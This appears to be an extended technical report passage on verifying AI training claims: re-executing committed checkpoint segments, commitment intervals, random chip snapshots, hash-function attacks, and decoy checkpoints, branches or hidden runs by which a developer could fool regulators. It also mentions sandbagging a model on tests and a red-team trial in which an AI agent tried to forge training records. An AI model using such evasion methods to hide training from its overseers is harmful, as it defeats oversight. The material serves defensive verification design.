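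Checking 29 segments instead of ten would catch at least 95% of runs in which a tenth of the segments were fabricated. The extra segments would add little time, since repeating ten took under 1.5 seconds. Most of the verifier's time went to its reference run, and the whole verification took 1.5 to 2.3 times as long as training the model again. No regulator could afford that for a frontier model, but a regulator could skip the reference run. Choi and colleagues set their tolerance by running the same segment several times and measuring how much the results differed.

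*SciCheck* has not yet run with a real ledger. In the experiments, the computer chose all ten segments at the start of each run and hid them from the forger. This secrecy matters only if the forger would use the information. If the ledger reveals the segments one epoch at a time, a forger can count them and, once all ten have appeared, safely fabricate the rest of the run. The formula holds only if the segments stay secret until the forger has committed the whole run.

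Waiting until the end would solve this, but the researcher would have to keep every checkpoint, which would lose the storage savings. The paper suggests checking each segment independently with a fixed probability. The number of checks would then vary from run to run, and the early checks would reveal nothing about the later ones.

Random checks are also much better at catching widespread fabrication than a single false segment. A researcher who tampered with only one segment, perhaps to plant a hidden behaviour in the model, would have a 1.5% to 12% chance of being caught in these experiments. The protocol also doesn't require the segments to follow on from one another, so a researcher could commit segments from one run and submit a model from another. To prevent this, the verifier would have to use the committed hashes to check that each segment starts from the weights where the previous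 one ended, and that the final segment ends with the submitted model.

The forger in these tests was also rather crude. A more careful one might adapt the forgeries that others devised against proof-of-learning, which take little compute, but the team did not try those. The pass rates are therefore good evidence about crude fabrication in small models, but weaker evidence about what a well-funded AI company could do.

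### Removing the tolerance

Any tolerance leaves some room for cheating, since a developer can make changes small enough to pass as noise. Recent projects have tried to remove the noise instead. Much of it comes from rounding, which can make a sum depend on the order of addition. If a computer keeps three significant digits, (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 gives 100, because it rounds each sum back down, but 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) gives 101. Chips add long lists of numbers in parallel, and the order can differ from one chip to another.

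In *OPEN-1B*, Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) trained a language model with 1.6 billion weights on 48 data-centre chips in about a month. They fixed the order of every sum and made similar rules for other sources of variation, so anyone can repeat any training step on a single consumer graphics card, an ordinary processor or an Apple chip and should get exactly the same weights. The verifier can therefore require the hashes to match, with no tolerance for small differences in the weights. The team published a hash for every step and a full checkpoint every hundred steps, and they invite volunteers to check different steps until they have covered the whole run.

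Training this way was about five times slower than with a standard, optimised setup. Hashing at every step cut the remaining speed by 22%, though the team expects to eliminate most of that loss by hashing on the graphics chips. Few companies would accept such a slowdown for their largest models. The volunteers also need the data and the weights. Donaghy and colleagues made these public, but a commercial developer would show them only to a trusted verifier.

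*ReplayAudit* (2026) repeated fine-tuning exactly, with less slowdown, on models with 7 billion to 14 billion weights. All 2,100 repeated steps matched, and the main tests took 9% to 11% longer per step than ordinary training. Donaghy and colleagues' method may have been slower partly because it required identical results on chips from several makers. Exact repetition was not enough when the record was incomplete. When the *ReplayAudit* team left out the hash of the original model, a cheat could swap in another model unnoticed. Without hashes of the training batches, a cheat could use data it had never committed to, and without hashes of the checkpoints, it could forge the last one.

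Exact repetition would help an honest developer too. If a disk failure destroyed a logged checkpoint, an ordinary re-run would give slightly different weights and therefore the wrong hash. With exact repetition, the developer could rerun training from the last surviving checkpoint before it and recover a file whose hash matches the log.

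## How often must checkpoints be committed?

A verifier can re-execute a segment of training only if the developer has committed a checkpoint at each end. Frequent commitments keep each segment short enough to repeat and leave the developer little time to rewrite its records before they become fixed. Inspectors who search randomly chosen chips for traces of undeclared training need a different kind of record, which each chip has to save only every week or two.

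### How long the developer can still change a record

Suppose a developer logs a checkpoint at midnight, 6 a.m., noon and 6 p.m. No entry covers a training step at 12:01 until 6 p.m. If the log has a merge delay, the public may not see that entry until later still. The log's receipt carries an earlier time, but a dishonest operator could backdate it. A verifier who doesn't trust the operator therefore has to assume that the developer could have rewritten its account of the step for as long as:

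W = Δ + m

Here Δ is the commitment interval and *m* is the merge delay. With entries every six hours and a merge delay of 24 hours, the window is 30 hours. With a static log that publishes within a minute, it is six hours and one minute. A verifier who relies only on a hash printed weekly in a newspaper must allow for a delay of up to seven days, so hourly entries would barely shorten the window.

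A large cluster can do a lot of training in that time. Take 100,000 chips that can each perform 10¹⁵ operations per second, and assume that training achieves 40% of that speed:

100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 86,400 seconds ≈ 3.5 × 10²⁴ operations per day

Chinchilla, a language model that DeepMind announced in 2022, took 5.76 × 10²³ operations to train, according to Shavit. This cluster could perform that many in about four hours, so it could complete about one and a half such runs in a six-hour window and seven and a half in a 30-hour window.

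A regulator can work backwards from the amount of training that it is willing to leave unfixed. If that amount is *B* operations and the cluster performs *R* operations per hour, then:

Δ ≤ B/R − m

To keep the training not yet fixed by the log below a tenth of the compute used to train Chinchilla, the interval between entries and the merge delay together can't exceed 24 minutes. With a 24-hour merge delay, no interval would be short enough. The same cluster would need 29 days to reach 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in New York's law, so daily entries would be more than enough for a rule that applies at that level.

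The window also limits how precisely the log can date the end of training. Suppose the developer promises to stop at noon on 1 March, and the entry for its final checkpoint appears at 11 a.m. the next day. With a 24-hour merge delay, that entry is on time. But if the operator backdated the receipt, the developer could have trained for almost 23 hours past the deadline.

Rewriting a record within the window still takes work, because the new version has to pass re-execution. A developer that wants to replace the record of an afternoon of forbidden training with a record of permitted training has to either do the permitted training as well, on spare chips, or hope that the verifier doesn't select that segment.

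Frequent entries do nothing to limit training that the developer never enters, such as a second model trained in secret.

### Segments short enough to repeat

Hardware noise limits how long a segment can be. Jia and colleagues model the noise as a small random error at each step, independent of earlier errors, and prove that the uncertainty about the final weights grows in proportion to the number of steps. Re-execution works only if the largest error in an honest segment stays well below the distance between two independently trained models, so that the verifier can set its tolerance between those two values.

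In experiments on small image classifiers, one checkpoint per pass through the data meant a segment of 390 steps. That offers little guidance for a large language model, which may see most of its data only once. The developer and the verifier would have to rerun honest segments of different lengths to find the length at which the error becomes too large. If training can be repeated exactly, this limit disappears because no noise builds up.

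The verifier's budget is a reason to make segments much shorter than the noise requires. Suppose a run lasts 1,000 hours, a tenth of its segments are false, and the verifier can afford to repeat ten hours of training. Since *k* random draws all miss with a probability of about (1 − s)ᵏ, many short segments are a better use of those ten hours than a few long ones:

| Segment length | Segments the verifier can repeat | Chance of drawing a false one |
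|---|---|---|
| 10 hours | 1 | 10% |
| 1 hour | 10 | 65% |
| 10 minutes | 60 | 99.8% |

This advantage disappears if the developer falsified only one stretch of a few minutes. The verifier repeats 1% of the training whatever the segment length, so it has about a 1% chance of finding that stretch.

A verifier may also want to check one particular step, perhaps because the reported error jumped there. It then has to start from the last checkpoint before that step and repeat everything in between. With a checkpoint every *g* steps, reaching a randomly chosen step takes (g + 1)/2 steps on average, which is 3 for a checkpoint every five steps and about 50 for one every hundred. It can take more in practice. In one *ReplayAudit* test with a checkpoint every five steps, the verifier repeated 34 steps to check eight, partly because confirming a change in the error sometimes meant repeating the previous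 interval too. Loading a checkpoint took only about 0.1 seconds, compared with about 3.5 seconds to repeat a step. But *ReplayAudit* fine-tuned a small set of added weights, so its checkpoints were far smaller than those of a full training run.

### Catching a run through random inspections

Shavit calculates how often a chip's firmware must save a hashed snapshot of the weights in its memory. Inspectors examine a random sample of the developer's chips and need only one snapshot from a forbidden run to detect it.

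The number of chips to inspect in each monitoring period is:

s ≥ (Tₘ / T) × log(1 − p) / log(1 − q)

q = (H / aTC) × (1 − e^(−f·Tₘ))

The symbols mean:

- *H*: the number of operations above which a run counts as large
- *a*: the operations one chip can perform in a day
- *T*: the length of the run in days
- *C*: the number of chips the developer owns
- *f*: the average number of snapshots each chip saves per day
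- *Tₘ*: the length of a monitoring period in days
- *p*: the probability with which inspectors want to catch the run
- *q*: the probability that inspecting one chip exposes the run

The formula follows from four steps:

1. A run of *H* operations that lasts *T* days needs at least H/(aT) chips. A randomly chosen chip is therefore one of them with a probability of H/(aTC).
2. Each chip saves its snapshots at random moments, so the chance that it saves none in a monitoring period is e^(−f·Tₘ). The chance that it saves at least one is 1 − e^(−f·Tₘ).
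3. Multiplying these two probabilities gives *q*.
4. Inspectors examine *s* chips in each of T/Tₘ periods. They miss the run every time with a probability of (1 − q)^(sT/Tₘ), which must be no more than 1 − p. Taking logarithms and solving for *s* gives the formula.

Shavit applies this to GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, which took 3.14 × 10²³ operations to train. A chip that performs 10¹⁵ operations per second would need about 3,640 days, so ten such chips could train the model in a year. Suppose the developer owns 1,000 chips, the monitoring period is 30 days, and inspectors want a 90% chance of catching the run. At an average of one snapshot per chip every ten days, they need 20 inspections per period, or about 243 a year.

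Changing only the snapshot rate gives:

| Snapshots per chip per day | Chance that a chip saves one in 30 days | Inspections per year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 26% | about 890 |
| 0.1 | 95% | about 243 |
| 1 | almost 100% | about 230 |

Taking a snapshot every ten days instead of every hundred saves about 650 inspections a year. Taking one every day saves only about another dozen, because at ten-day intervals nearly every chip in the run already has a snapshot. The remaining difficulty is finding the ten chips among the thousand, which extra snapshots don't make easier.

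The number of inspections needed grows with the developer's stock of chips. Finding the same run among 100,000 chips takes about 24,300 inspections a year. Larger runs are easier to find because they occupy more chips. Finding a run of about 10²⁵ operations among the same 100,000 chips would take 771 inspections a year.

Shavit proves that spreading a training run over more chips only increases the chance of detection, even if most of the chips are used too briefly to save a snapshot. The total chip time stays the same, and so does the expected number of snapshots. Using fewer chips for longer does reduce the chance of detection, but by less than 5% even if the run takes a hundred times as long.

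The guarantee covers only runs of at least 2*H* operations. A snapshot from the first *H* operations isn't incriminating, because the developer could have stopped training right after it. To be sure of catching runs the size of GPT-3, a regulator would have to set *H* to half that size, which roughly doubles the number of inspections.

The formula can't set a schedule for a voluntary log, because it assumes that firmware takes snapshots of whatever is in the chip's memory, even during a run the developer wants to hide.

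### Fixed or random times

Shavit says the chips must take their snapshots at random moments. If they always took them at noon, the developer could load harmless weights at 11:59 and bring back the real ones afterwards. In the proposed design, the firmware has a small chance of interrupting the chip at each clock tick, without warning the software. Shavit also considers letting a server that the verifier trusts trigger the snapshots. That design would have to stop the developer from swapping the weights before passing the signal on to its chips.

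In a voluntary log, fixed commitment times make a missing entry obvious and guarantee a maximum interval between entries. But they also let a developer that is inventing a training run write up its records in batches, just before each deadline.

Random requests would make it harder for a developer to rewrite the record between commitments. Suppose a beacon publishes a random number every ten minutes. The developer hashes each number together with the run identifier, and if the result is divisible by 36, which happens every six hours on average, it must log a hash of its current weights within five minutes. The developer can't predict when these requests will come, so it needs a plausible checkpoint ready at all times. It would have about five minutes plus the merge delay, rather than hours, to rewrite the record of the requested moments.

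But random requests alone leave long gaps. There are 144 beacon values in a day, so the chance of going 24 hours without a request is (35/36)¹⁴⁴, or 1.7%. In a 90-day run with about 360 requests, the developer could expect around six gaps longer than a day. A sensible schedule would require an entry every six hours and add random requests in between.

Even a surprise request can't show what the chips were doing. The developer can keep a checkpoint of its declared run on disk, use the chips for something else, and log the stored checkpoint's hash when the request comes. To catch this, the verifier would have to notice that the declared run was progressing too slowly for the number of chips.

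### What to log during a pause

A developer that has stopped training has no new checkpoints to log. If it logs nothing, a monitor can't tell a pause from hidden training or a broken logging system.

A developer could log the hash of its last checkpoint again every day, but this would show only that it hasn't declared any further progress on that run. It wouldn't show that the developer still has the file, because anyone can copy an old hash from the public log.

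The developer could prove each day that the checkpoint file still exists by putting a new beacon value *r* in front of it and logging H(r ‖ file). Computing this hash requires reading the whole file after *r* becomes public, and a verifier can check the hash later by repeating the calculation on the file. With SHA-256, *r* must come before the file. Otherwise, the developer could process the file once, save the short intermediate result, delete the file, and finish the calculation with each new value.

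This still says nothing about the chips, which could be training another model while the old one sits on a disk. A more useful entry would also cover what the machines are doing. The developer could keep a private status record like this one and log its hash every day:

```
beacon value               e81f06b2...
stopped runs               run 7
last record of run 7       5c1be947...
beacon + weights of run 7  40d7c9ae...
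continuing runs            run 9 (safety tests)
machine records (salted)   3fa9c210...
preceding status record    b6620d18...
```

The machine records would list which job each chip ran that day and how much electricity each building used. The developer could falsify them, but it would have to do so by the next day, before it knew which electricity bills or staff accounts an inspector would later compare them with. The list of continuing runs matters because a pause may be partial, as Anthropic's was in 2026. During a partial pause, a log with no entries would be suspicious.

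The most informative check comes when training resumes after a pause. The developer should link the first new record to the last one before the pause, and derive the new segment's seed from a beacon value published after the pause. The verifier should always repeat this segment, not just when it is randomly selected. If the result matches, the declared run continued from the weights it had when it stopped. A developer that had secretly trained the model further couldn't pass off the improved version as the old one, though it might still have trained a separate model.

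### Storage and interruptions

The hashes themselves take up almost no space, but the checkpoints behind them do. With its optimizer state, the model with 405 billion weights in the earlier example takes up 4,050 GB per checkpoint. If the developer trained it for 90 days and kept every checkpoint, it would need:

| Interval | Checkpoints | Storage |
|---|---|---|
| 6 hours | 360 | 1.5 million GB |
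| 1 hour | 2,160 | 8.7 million GB |
| 10 minutes | 12,960 | 52 million GB |

Small models have the same problem on a smaller scale. In *SciCheck*, the weights of the largest model would fit in about 2 MB, but keeping every checkpoint would have taken 3.8 GB.

A developer can hash checkpoints more often than it saves them. In Jin and colleagues' scheme, the cloud company can save only some checkpoints and recompute the others from the nearest saved state when the customer wants to check them. The recomputed checkpoint has to match the logged hash, so this works only if the computation is exactly repeatable. If some layers are not exactly repeatable, the company can save those at every checkpoint and the rest less often.

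Jia and colleagues suggest saving weights at 16-bit instead of 32-bit precision, which halves the storage. The verifier would then start from slightly rounded weights, so its tolerance would need to allow for the rounding.

Saving less often also makes each check more expensive, because there are more steps to repeat. Liu and Sharma give a formula for the average cost per training step:

cost = γ/N + ½εp(N − 1)

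Saving and repeating steps take the least total time when the developer saves about every *N* = √(2γ/εp) steps, where γ is the time one save takes, ε is the time needed to repeat one step, and *p* is the share of steps that someone checks. Suppose a save takes four seconds and a step takes ten. If someone checks 1% of steps, the developer should save about every 9 steps. If they check one step in 10,000, it should save about every 89 steps. These figures leave out the cost of long-term storage, which would favour saving less often.

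Saving can also interrupt training. Hashing the example model with 1,000 parallel streams takes about four seconds. If training stops for this, hourly hashing takes up about 0.1% of the running time, and hashing every minute takes up almost 7%. A developer can avoid most of this delay by copying the weights to ordinary memory and hashing the copy while training continues. In *ReplayAudit*, a similar arrangement cut the delay at each checkpoint from about 184 milliseconds to 5.5.

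Random snapshots on individual chips are harder to hide in this way. Shavit points out that the chips in a large run work in step, so all of them may have to wait while one saves its memory. With 100,000 chips and 0.1 snapshots per chip per day, the run would be interrupted 10,000 times a day. If each interruption lasted one second, the run would lose almost 12% of its time. At one snapshot per chip per day, a day's interruptions would take longer than a day. In the GPT-3 example, the gain from those extra snapshots was about a dozen inspections a year.

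Shavit expects this overhead to grow in proportion to the amount of training and argues that developers would accept 1% much more easily than 20%. In arms control, demanding the strictest possible checks has sometimes made countries less likely to comply.

### Committing at every step

The shortest possible interval is a single training step. *ReplayAudit* committed a checkpoint at every step of fine-tuning. Hashing the training state added at most 0.74% to the time per step, and committing and saving it added at most 0.20%. Most of the overhead came from making the computation exactly repeatable, which added 13% to 77% in a benchmark separate from the main tests, with the highest figures for long inputs. Hashing was fast partly because there were so few weights to hash. Hashing a whole model at every step, as Donaghy and colleagues did, slowed training far more.

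*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, September 2026) hashes a much smaller summary of the weights, called a sketch, at each step instead of hashing all the weights. It computes the sketch by multiplying each table of weights by a fixed, narrow table of random numbers.

In a simplified example, multiplying each of the four weights 0.12, −0.80, 0.33 and 0.57 by 0.5 and adding the results gives 0.11. If someone changes the third weight to 0.34, the sum becomes 0.115. To hide the change, they have to alter another weight too, for example by lowering the last one to 0.56. With *l* columns of random numbers instead of one, a change to a row of weights can stay hidden only if it alters at least *l* + 1 weights in that row. A cheater therefore has to change many weights, which makes the changes easier to find by checking a weight at random.

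Each step then goes as follows:

1. The system records a sketch of the weights, a hash of the optimizer state and a hash of the training batch.
2. The step runs, and the system records the new sketch and the new optimizer hash.
3. A random number calculated from these records decides whether to check the step. In the tests, this happened for 1% of steps.
4. If the step is chosen, the system runs it again, compares the sketch and the full optimizer state, and also compares one randomly chosen weight.

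The trainer commits to a result before learning whether the system will check it. With a 1% chance of a check at each step, a single false step will usually go undetected. But if 300 steps are false and each would fail a check, the chance that all of them go undetected is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%.

The check happens immediately, so the system doesn't need to store a checkpoint for every step. It keeps a temporary copy of the optimizer state and recovers the old weights by subtracting the latest update from the new ones. The trainer can also stream each record to an outside server during training, which would limit the time available to rewrite a record to roughly the duration of one step plus its transmission.

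On the largest model that Liu and Sharma tested, with 2 billion weights split across two chips, training took up to 1.19 times as long and used up to 1.11 times as much memory. Nobody has yet shown that the overhead stays this low on thousands of chips. Liu and Sharma also searched for altered weights that would leave the sketch unchanged, using a model with 100 million weights, but the sketch exposed every altered version.

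The main weakness of this scheme is that the checking takes place on the trainer's own machine. The disguised program, which Liu and Sharma assume nobody can forge, repeats the training there and signs the results, and outsiders check only the signed record. In most of the other schemes, a verifier repeats the training on a machine it trusts. Liu and Sharma's proofs can instead rely on a cryptographic method that proves the program ran correctly, but they chose the disguised program because it is faster.

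They didn't commission a full security audit. As a limited test, they gave a copy of the software to an AI coding agent, Kimi K3, and asked it to produce a valid record for a model trained on undeclared data. The agent hadn't succeeded after eight hours. A large AI company would have months to try, with full control of the machine. If it learned to forge the program's signatures, it could produce a false record for every step of a run.

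## How could a developer commit to decoy checkpoints in advance?

Re-execution can show that a developer trained a checkpoint, but not that the checkpoint was its latest or its best. A developer that has logged several models can wait until a regulator asks, then reveal the one that best supports its claims and keep the rest secret. The revealed model will still match its logged hash, and its logged date will be correct.

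### Sealed predictions

People who publish hashes of predictions have the same problem. In January 2011, Quirinus_Quirrell posted a SHA-1 hash on the forum LessWrong, in *a sealed prediction*, and promised to write about the prediction later. Several readers copied the hash into their own comments so that the author couldn't change it unnoticed, but nothing obliged the author to reveal the prediction. One reader pointed out that the author need never mention a false prediction again, and suggested assuming it was wrong if the text hadn't appeared within a few months. Nearly eight years later it still hadn't appeared. A commenter who had seen many hashed predictions but never an opened one wrote that a successful opening would now be about as impressive as a lottery win, given all the losing tickets.

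Anyone can appear to have made a correct prediction by posting a hash of every possible answer and later opening only the correct one. Four yes-or-no questions have sixteen possible sets of answers, so sixteen hashes are enough to guarantee a perfect prediction. Readers can judge the opened prediction only if they know how many others the author sealed, and on a forum an author can hide that number by posting under several names. A checkpoint log makes a developer's entries easier to count, because the registered developer signs each one and nobody can remove it, but it still needs a rule about entries that stay sealed.

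The simplest proposal, from another LessWrong thread, *is there a convenient way to make sealed predictions*, is for the author to promise publicly to reveal the text after a certain number of years. That depends on the author keeping the promise. George, in *Sealed Predictions*, describes a web app that instead publishes the text itself on a date the user sets, whether or not the prediction came true. Users can't delete claims, because otherwise they could make many similar ones and delete the failures. George also considered allowing deletions but listing them publicly.

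shabda, in *Predic-tweet*, outlines a way to open a prediction without its author's help. The author encrypts the text so that any two of three parties can open it: the author, a notary, and a service that releases its key on a fixed schedule. Once that key is public, the notary can open the prediction alone. The author and the notary could still agree to keep it sealed.

All these designs eventually make the text public, and few developers would agree to publish their best model. A checkpoint log therefore needs a verifier with the right to make developers privately reveal the checkpoints behind their hashes.

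### Why the weights have to exist first

A developer might want to log a hash in February and later match it to weights trained in May. *Herding Hash Functions and the Nostradamus Attack* (Kelsey and Kohno, 2006) shows how to do this with a weak enough hash function. In the paper's example, a man who claims to predict the future publishes a hash in early 2006 and says it is the hash of a message giving the year's closing share prices. In 2007 he produces a message that begins with the correct prices, continues with vague prophecies, and matches the hash.

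The attack takes advantage of how SHA-256 and its older relatives work. They read a file one block at a time, combine each block with a short running value called the state, and output the last state as the hash. Two files that reach the same state and continue with the same blocks will therefore have the same hash. The forger proceeds as follows:

1. It starts with 2ᵏ different states and searches for blocks that make pairs of them meet. This halves the number of states. It repeats the search until a single state is left, which gives the hash *H*.
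2. It publishes *H*.
3. After the event, it writes the beginning of the file it wants and tries extra blocks until the file reaches one of the prepared states.
4. It adds the blocks that lead from that state to *H*.

With SHA-256, the added blocks would total about 6 kilobytes, which a forger could easily hide in a checkpoint of several terabytes. The forger has to choose the file's length in advance, but this would be easy because successive checkpoints of one model are usually the same size. Kelsey and Kohno describe a fraud equivalent to backdating a model, in which an inventor sends hashes to a timestamping service at regular intervals, waits for somebody else's invention, and fits a description of it to an old hash.

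The obstacle is the amount of computation. For a hash of *n* bits, the first step takes about 2^(n/2 + k/2 + 2) attempts and the third about 2^(n − k). Preparing more states makes the later search shorter but the preparation longer. With the best balance between them, the totals are:

| Hash function | Length in bits | Attempts needed |
|---|---|---|
| MD5 | 128 | 2⁸⁷ |
| SHA-1 | 160 | 2¹⁰⁸ |
| SHA-256 | 256 | 2¹⁷² |

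A forger who could compute 10²¹ hashes per second would need about 2 × 10²³ years for the last of these.

If a hash function is broken, shortcuts make it feasible to create different files with the same hash. In November 2007, Stevens, Lenstra and de Weger announced in *Predicting the winner of the 2008 US Presidential Elections* (2007) that they had predicted the result with a PlayStation 3, and they published the MD5 hash of their prediction. They had prepared twelve PDF files with that hash, each naming a different winner, including Barack Obama and Paris Hilton. Making two files collide took less than two days on the PlayStation and an ordinary PC. Nobody who examined one file could tell that the other eleven existed.

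All twelve files were ready before the election, so this version of the method would not let a developer backdate a model it had not yet trained. But a developer could log a single MD5 hash that matched a dozen checkpoints, then reveal whichever one was convenient when asked to open the entry.

No published method can find two files with the same SHA-256 hash. The function processes each block in 64 steps, and researchers test it by attacking shortened versions. In *Pushing the Limit of Memory-efficient Collision Attack Framework for SHA-2* (2026), Li, Liu and colleagues found practical collisions for 35 steps, up from the previous best of 31, and theoretical attacks on up to 37. Finding a file that matches a given hash is harder, and *Practical Preimages for 19- and 20-Step SHA-256 with Standard Padding* (2026) reaches only 20 steps.

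Recent news makes relying on hash functions slightly less comfortable. In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) said that, while testing unreleased models, the companies' researchers had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies haven't said which algorithms are affected. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) reports that the US standards agency NIST hasn't either, and that its one statement gives no technical details. The Hacker News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Confirm Internet Cryptography Weaknesses Found During AI Model Testing* (2026) reports Mozilla's understanding that the advance affects at least one widely used public-key system. Hash functions belong instead to symmetric cryptography, which *LLMs won't break symmetric crypto* (Aumasson, 2026) argued was safe from language models in July, before the December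 disclosures.

The signatures on tree heads and timestamp tokens come from public-key systems. If someone learned to forge them, the hashes would still bind the developer, but a verifier could no longer rely on a signature alone for the date. Log operators therefore have a good reason to timestamp their old tree heads again using the newer signature standards, which the companies say are unaffected.

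### Entries with no model behind them

If the hash function is sound, the developer has to prepare its decoys before logging them. The easiest decoy to make is a random string of the same length as a real hash.

Random entries are most useful to a cheating developer during a partial pause. The developer might stop its main run on 1 March and announce that it will continue only run 9, a series of safety tests. It could then log a random string for run 9 every six hours while using the chips to train a new model. Outsiders would see an active run that seems to explain the electricity use, and the developer could claim that it used its machines only for permitted work.

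The remedy is to require developers to produce the file behind any logged hash on demand, as Shavit proposes for chip snapshots. The file must also load as a working model, because a developer could otherwise log the hash of a file of random bytes, keep the file, and produce it when asked.

The verifier doesn't need to open everything, provided that it chooses the entries at random after the developer has logged them. If 20 of 1,000 entries can't be opened, each request has a 98% chance of landing on a good one. The chance that 100 requests hit at least one of the 20 is:

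1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 87%

If the verifier never picks the same entry twice, the figure is 88%. The simple formula gives these chances for other numbers of requests:

| Random requests | Chance of hitting at least one of the 20 |
|---|---|
| 10 | 18% |
| 50 | 64% |
| 100 | 87% |
| 200 | 98% |

Hashing 100 checkpoints of the 405-billion-weight model from the earlier examples would take about seven minutes on 1,000 parallel streams, although moving and loading the files would take much longer.

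A developer could try to dilute the sample by logging 9,000 genuine checkpoints of tiny models, which cost almost nothing to train. The 20 bad entries would then be only 0.2% of the log, and 100 requests would have an 18% chance of finding one. The verifier can prevent this by opening a fixed share of the entries instead of a fixed number. Opening 1,000 of the 10,000 brings the chance back to about 86%. The verifier could also draw entries in proportion to the computing each segment used, so that it would rarely pick tiny models.

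As with re-execution, random requests would probably miss a single bad entry. But a developer hiding a two-month run would need about 240 bad entries, one every six hours, and could not expect the verifier to miss them all.

Slightly altered copies of a real checkpoint would survive an opening, so the verifier has to catch those by re-execution.

### Branches and earlier checkpoints

A developer with a real run can use its earlier checkpoints as decoys. These take no extra work to make, and they hold up when opened because each is a working model. The developer can open the January checkpoint, call it the latest, and say that the February entries came from a failed experiment. This supports the false claim that the developer had made less progress by the start of the pause than it really had.

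Branches give the developer more choice. In the diagram below, the developer copies checkpoint B and continues training along two branches. One branch gets the best data and most of the chips, and the other gets ordinary text and a few spare machines.

```
A --- B --- C --- D      strong branch
       \
        E --- F          weak branch
```

On 1 March the developer names F as its latest model, stops training it, and invites the regulator to check. The developer may keep training D in secret. Making the copy takes almost no compute, and a few hours of training on the weak branch are enough to produce several convincing checkpoints.

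Linking each record to the preceding one does not prevent this, because a link fixes only what came before a checkpoint. C and E can both list B as their predecessor, and both chains will pass verification. The log also needs a rule that each run identifier stands for one declared run, in which every record has at most one successor. A developer that wants to branch must open a new identifier and list the parent checkpoint in its first record.

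The verifier can then ask for every record in the log, without the weights. Each record in the sample format holds six hashes and a step number, which take up about 200 bytes, so 1,000 records take up about 200 kilobytes. The salted hashes keep the code, settings and data secret. The verifier can draw the whole family tree from these records and see that run 7 continued after the checkpoint the developer calls its last.

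To keep the strong branch out of the tree, the developer could give it a new identifier and claim that it started from random weights. Opening the first entry would expose the false claim, because weights no longer look random after even a few steps of training.

Honest developers routinely branch, either to return to an earlier checkpoint after a fault or to turn one finished model into several products. Banning this would be pointless, so the rule should require only that developers declare each branch when it begins and leave abandoned branches in the log. *SciCheck* similarly lets a researcher explore in private, but once they post a plan for a training run, the ledger keeps the plan and the verdict, even if the verifier rejects the run.

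### A weaker run in place of the main one

A developer may prefer a decoy that is unrelated to its main model. It can train a small model separately, present it as its flagship, and describe the real flagship as a routine experiment. This requires a complete extra training run, though perhaps at only a hundredth of the main run's cost. The developer can then truthfully say it has stopped training the small model while falsely claiming to have nothing better.

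The family tree shows how the checkpoints are related but not which is the most capable. The developer should therefore have to name its current frontier checkpoint, meaning its most capable model so far, whenever it logs a checkpoint. During a pause, a line in the daily status record would be enough. The developer could still name the wrong model, but the log would contain a dated statement, so in June it could no longer claim that it had never called the small model its best.

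To test the statement, the verifier opens the last checkpoint of every run and gives each the same tests as the named one. If any does clearly better, the statement was false. "Most capable" leaves some room for argument, since one model may be better at programming and another at biology. The amount of computing used to train each model, added up along its chain of records, is easier to check, but it doesn't reflect improvements from better data. A rule could require the developer to name both the model with the most training and the one with the best scores. A developer might also train its strongest model to do badly on the tests, so unimpressive scores from a heavily trained model would be a reason to look more closely.

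Random requests alone would probably find a large main run. A 90-day run with an entry every six hours has 360 entries, and 100 random requests among 1,000 entries have practically no chance of missing all of them. A short final stage of training is easier to miss. A two-day stage has only eight entries, and 100 requests find at least one of them with a probability of 55%. The verifier should therefore always open the last entry of each run and use random requests for the others.

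### Segments joined to another run's model

When a pause ends, a developer could exploit a protocol that doesn't check whether the segments form one continuous run, such as *SciCheck*'s. For example, the developer could train a model in secret in April and May, restart its declared run on 1 June, and release the secret model in mid-June as the result of that run. Any June segment that the verifier repeats would be genuine. The preparation would take two weeks of real training, which the developer may have wanted to do anyway, and would support the claim that all the progress came after the pause.

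A verifier can close this gap by comparing the committed hashes from one segment to the next, up to the released model. This is almost instant even for a long run, since each comparison involves only 32 bytes.

The developer can respond by logging the secret model as the direct successor of a June checkpoint. All the links are then correct, but one segment contains a jump that the recorded training could not have produced. A random draw would probably miss that segment, so the verifier should always repeat the last segment before a release and the first segment after a pause. If the developer spread the jump over 20 segments in a run of 1,000, a verifier who repeated 100 segments at random would have the same 87% chance of finding at least one of the 20.

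### Lost files and deleted checkpoints

A developer that can't open an entry will usually offer an innocent explanation, such as a disk failure or the expense of keeping every checkpoint. Choi and colleagues note that developers already save checkpoints routinely during large runs, so a developer can hardly claim that it never had the file. But it may well have deleted the file to make room for later checkpoints.

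If the rules allowed no losses, they would fail many honest developers. If a careful developer loses 2 checkpoints in 1,000, a verifier who makes 100 random requests will request at least one of the lost ones about 18% of the time. Allowing one failure in 100 requests reduces the chance of failing this developer to under 2%, but it also reduces the chance of catching a developer with 20 bad entries in 1,000 from 87% to 60%.

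It is better to test the developer's excuse for a missing checkpoint. If the noon checkpoint is missing but those from 6 a.m. and 6 p.m. have survived, the verifier can start from the first, repeat the twelve hours of training, and compare the result with the second. If they match, within the tolerance for hardware noise, the developer hid nothing important by omitting the noon checkpoint. The developer should supply the chips for this test. Repeating half a day of a frontier run costs more than storing a second copy of the checkpoints in another building, so the developer would have a reason to keep backups.

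If the neighbouring checkpoints are missing too, or the noise over twelve hours is too great, the regulator can't tell an accident from a decoy. It should then treat the stretch as unexplained and give the developer no credit for it. A LessWrong reader similarly proposed counting a long silence as a wrong prediction. The regulator can do this without accusing anyone of fraud, because a developer that claims to have paused has to support the claim, and it can't do so with an entry it can't open.

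The developer should have to log a lost checkpoint file as soon as it discovers the loss. If it reports the loss only after the verifier has picked that entry, the verifier should count it as a failed opening. A developer could try to get around this rule by logging a random string and reporting the file lost a week later, so the verifier should test reported losses more often than other entries.

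Planned deletions are easier to handle because the developer can wait before deleting anything. It logs its intention to delete a group of checkpoints, and the next value from a random beacon determines which of them the verifier will inspect. Once the verifier has inspected those, the developer may delete the rest. It should always keep the last checkpoint of each run, those where a branch begins, and those on either side of a pause. If it also keeps a tenth of the others, storage for the 360 checkpoints in the earlier example falls from about 1.5 million GB to roughly 150,000 GB. The developer should keep the small records permanently.

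A deadline for openings can be generous, because restoring terabytes from an archive may take days. The extra time doesn't help a developer that has logged a random string, since it could not make a matching file even in a hundred years. The deadline only has to stop the developer from delaying until nobody cares about the answer.

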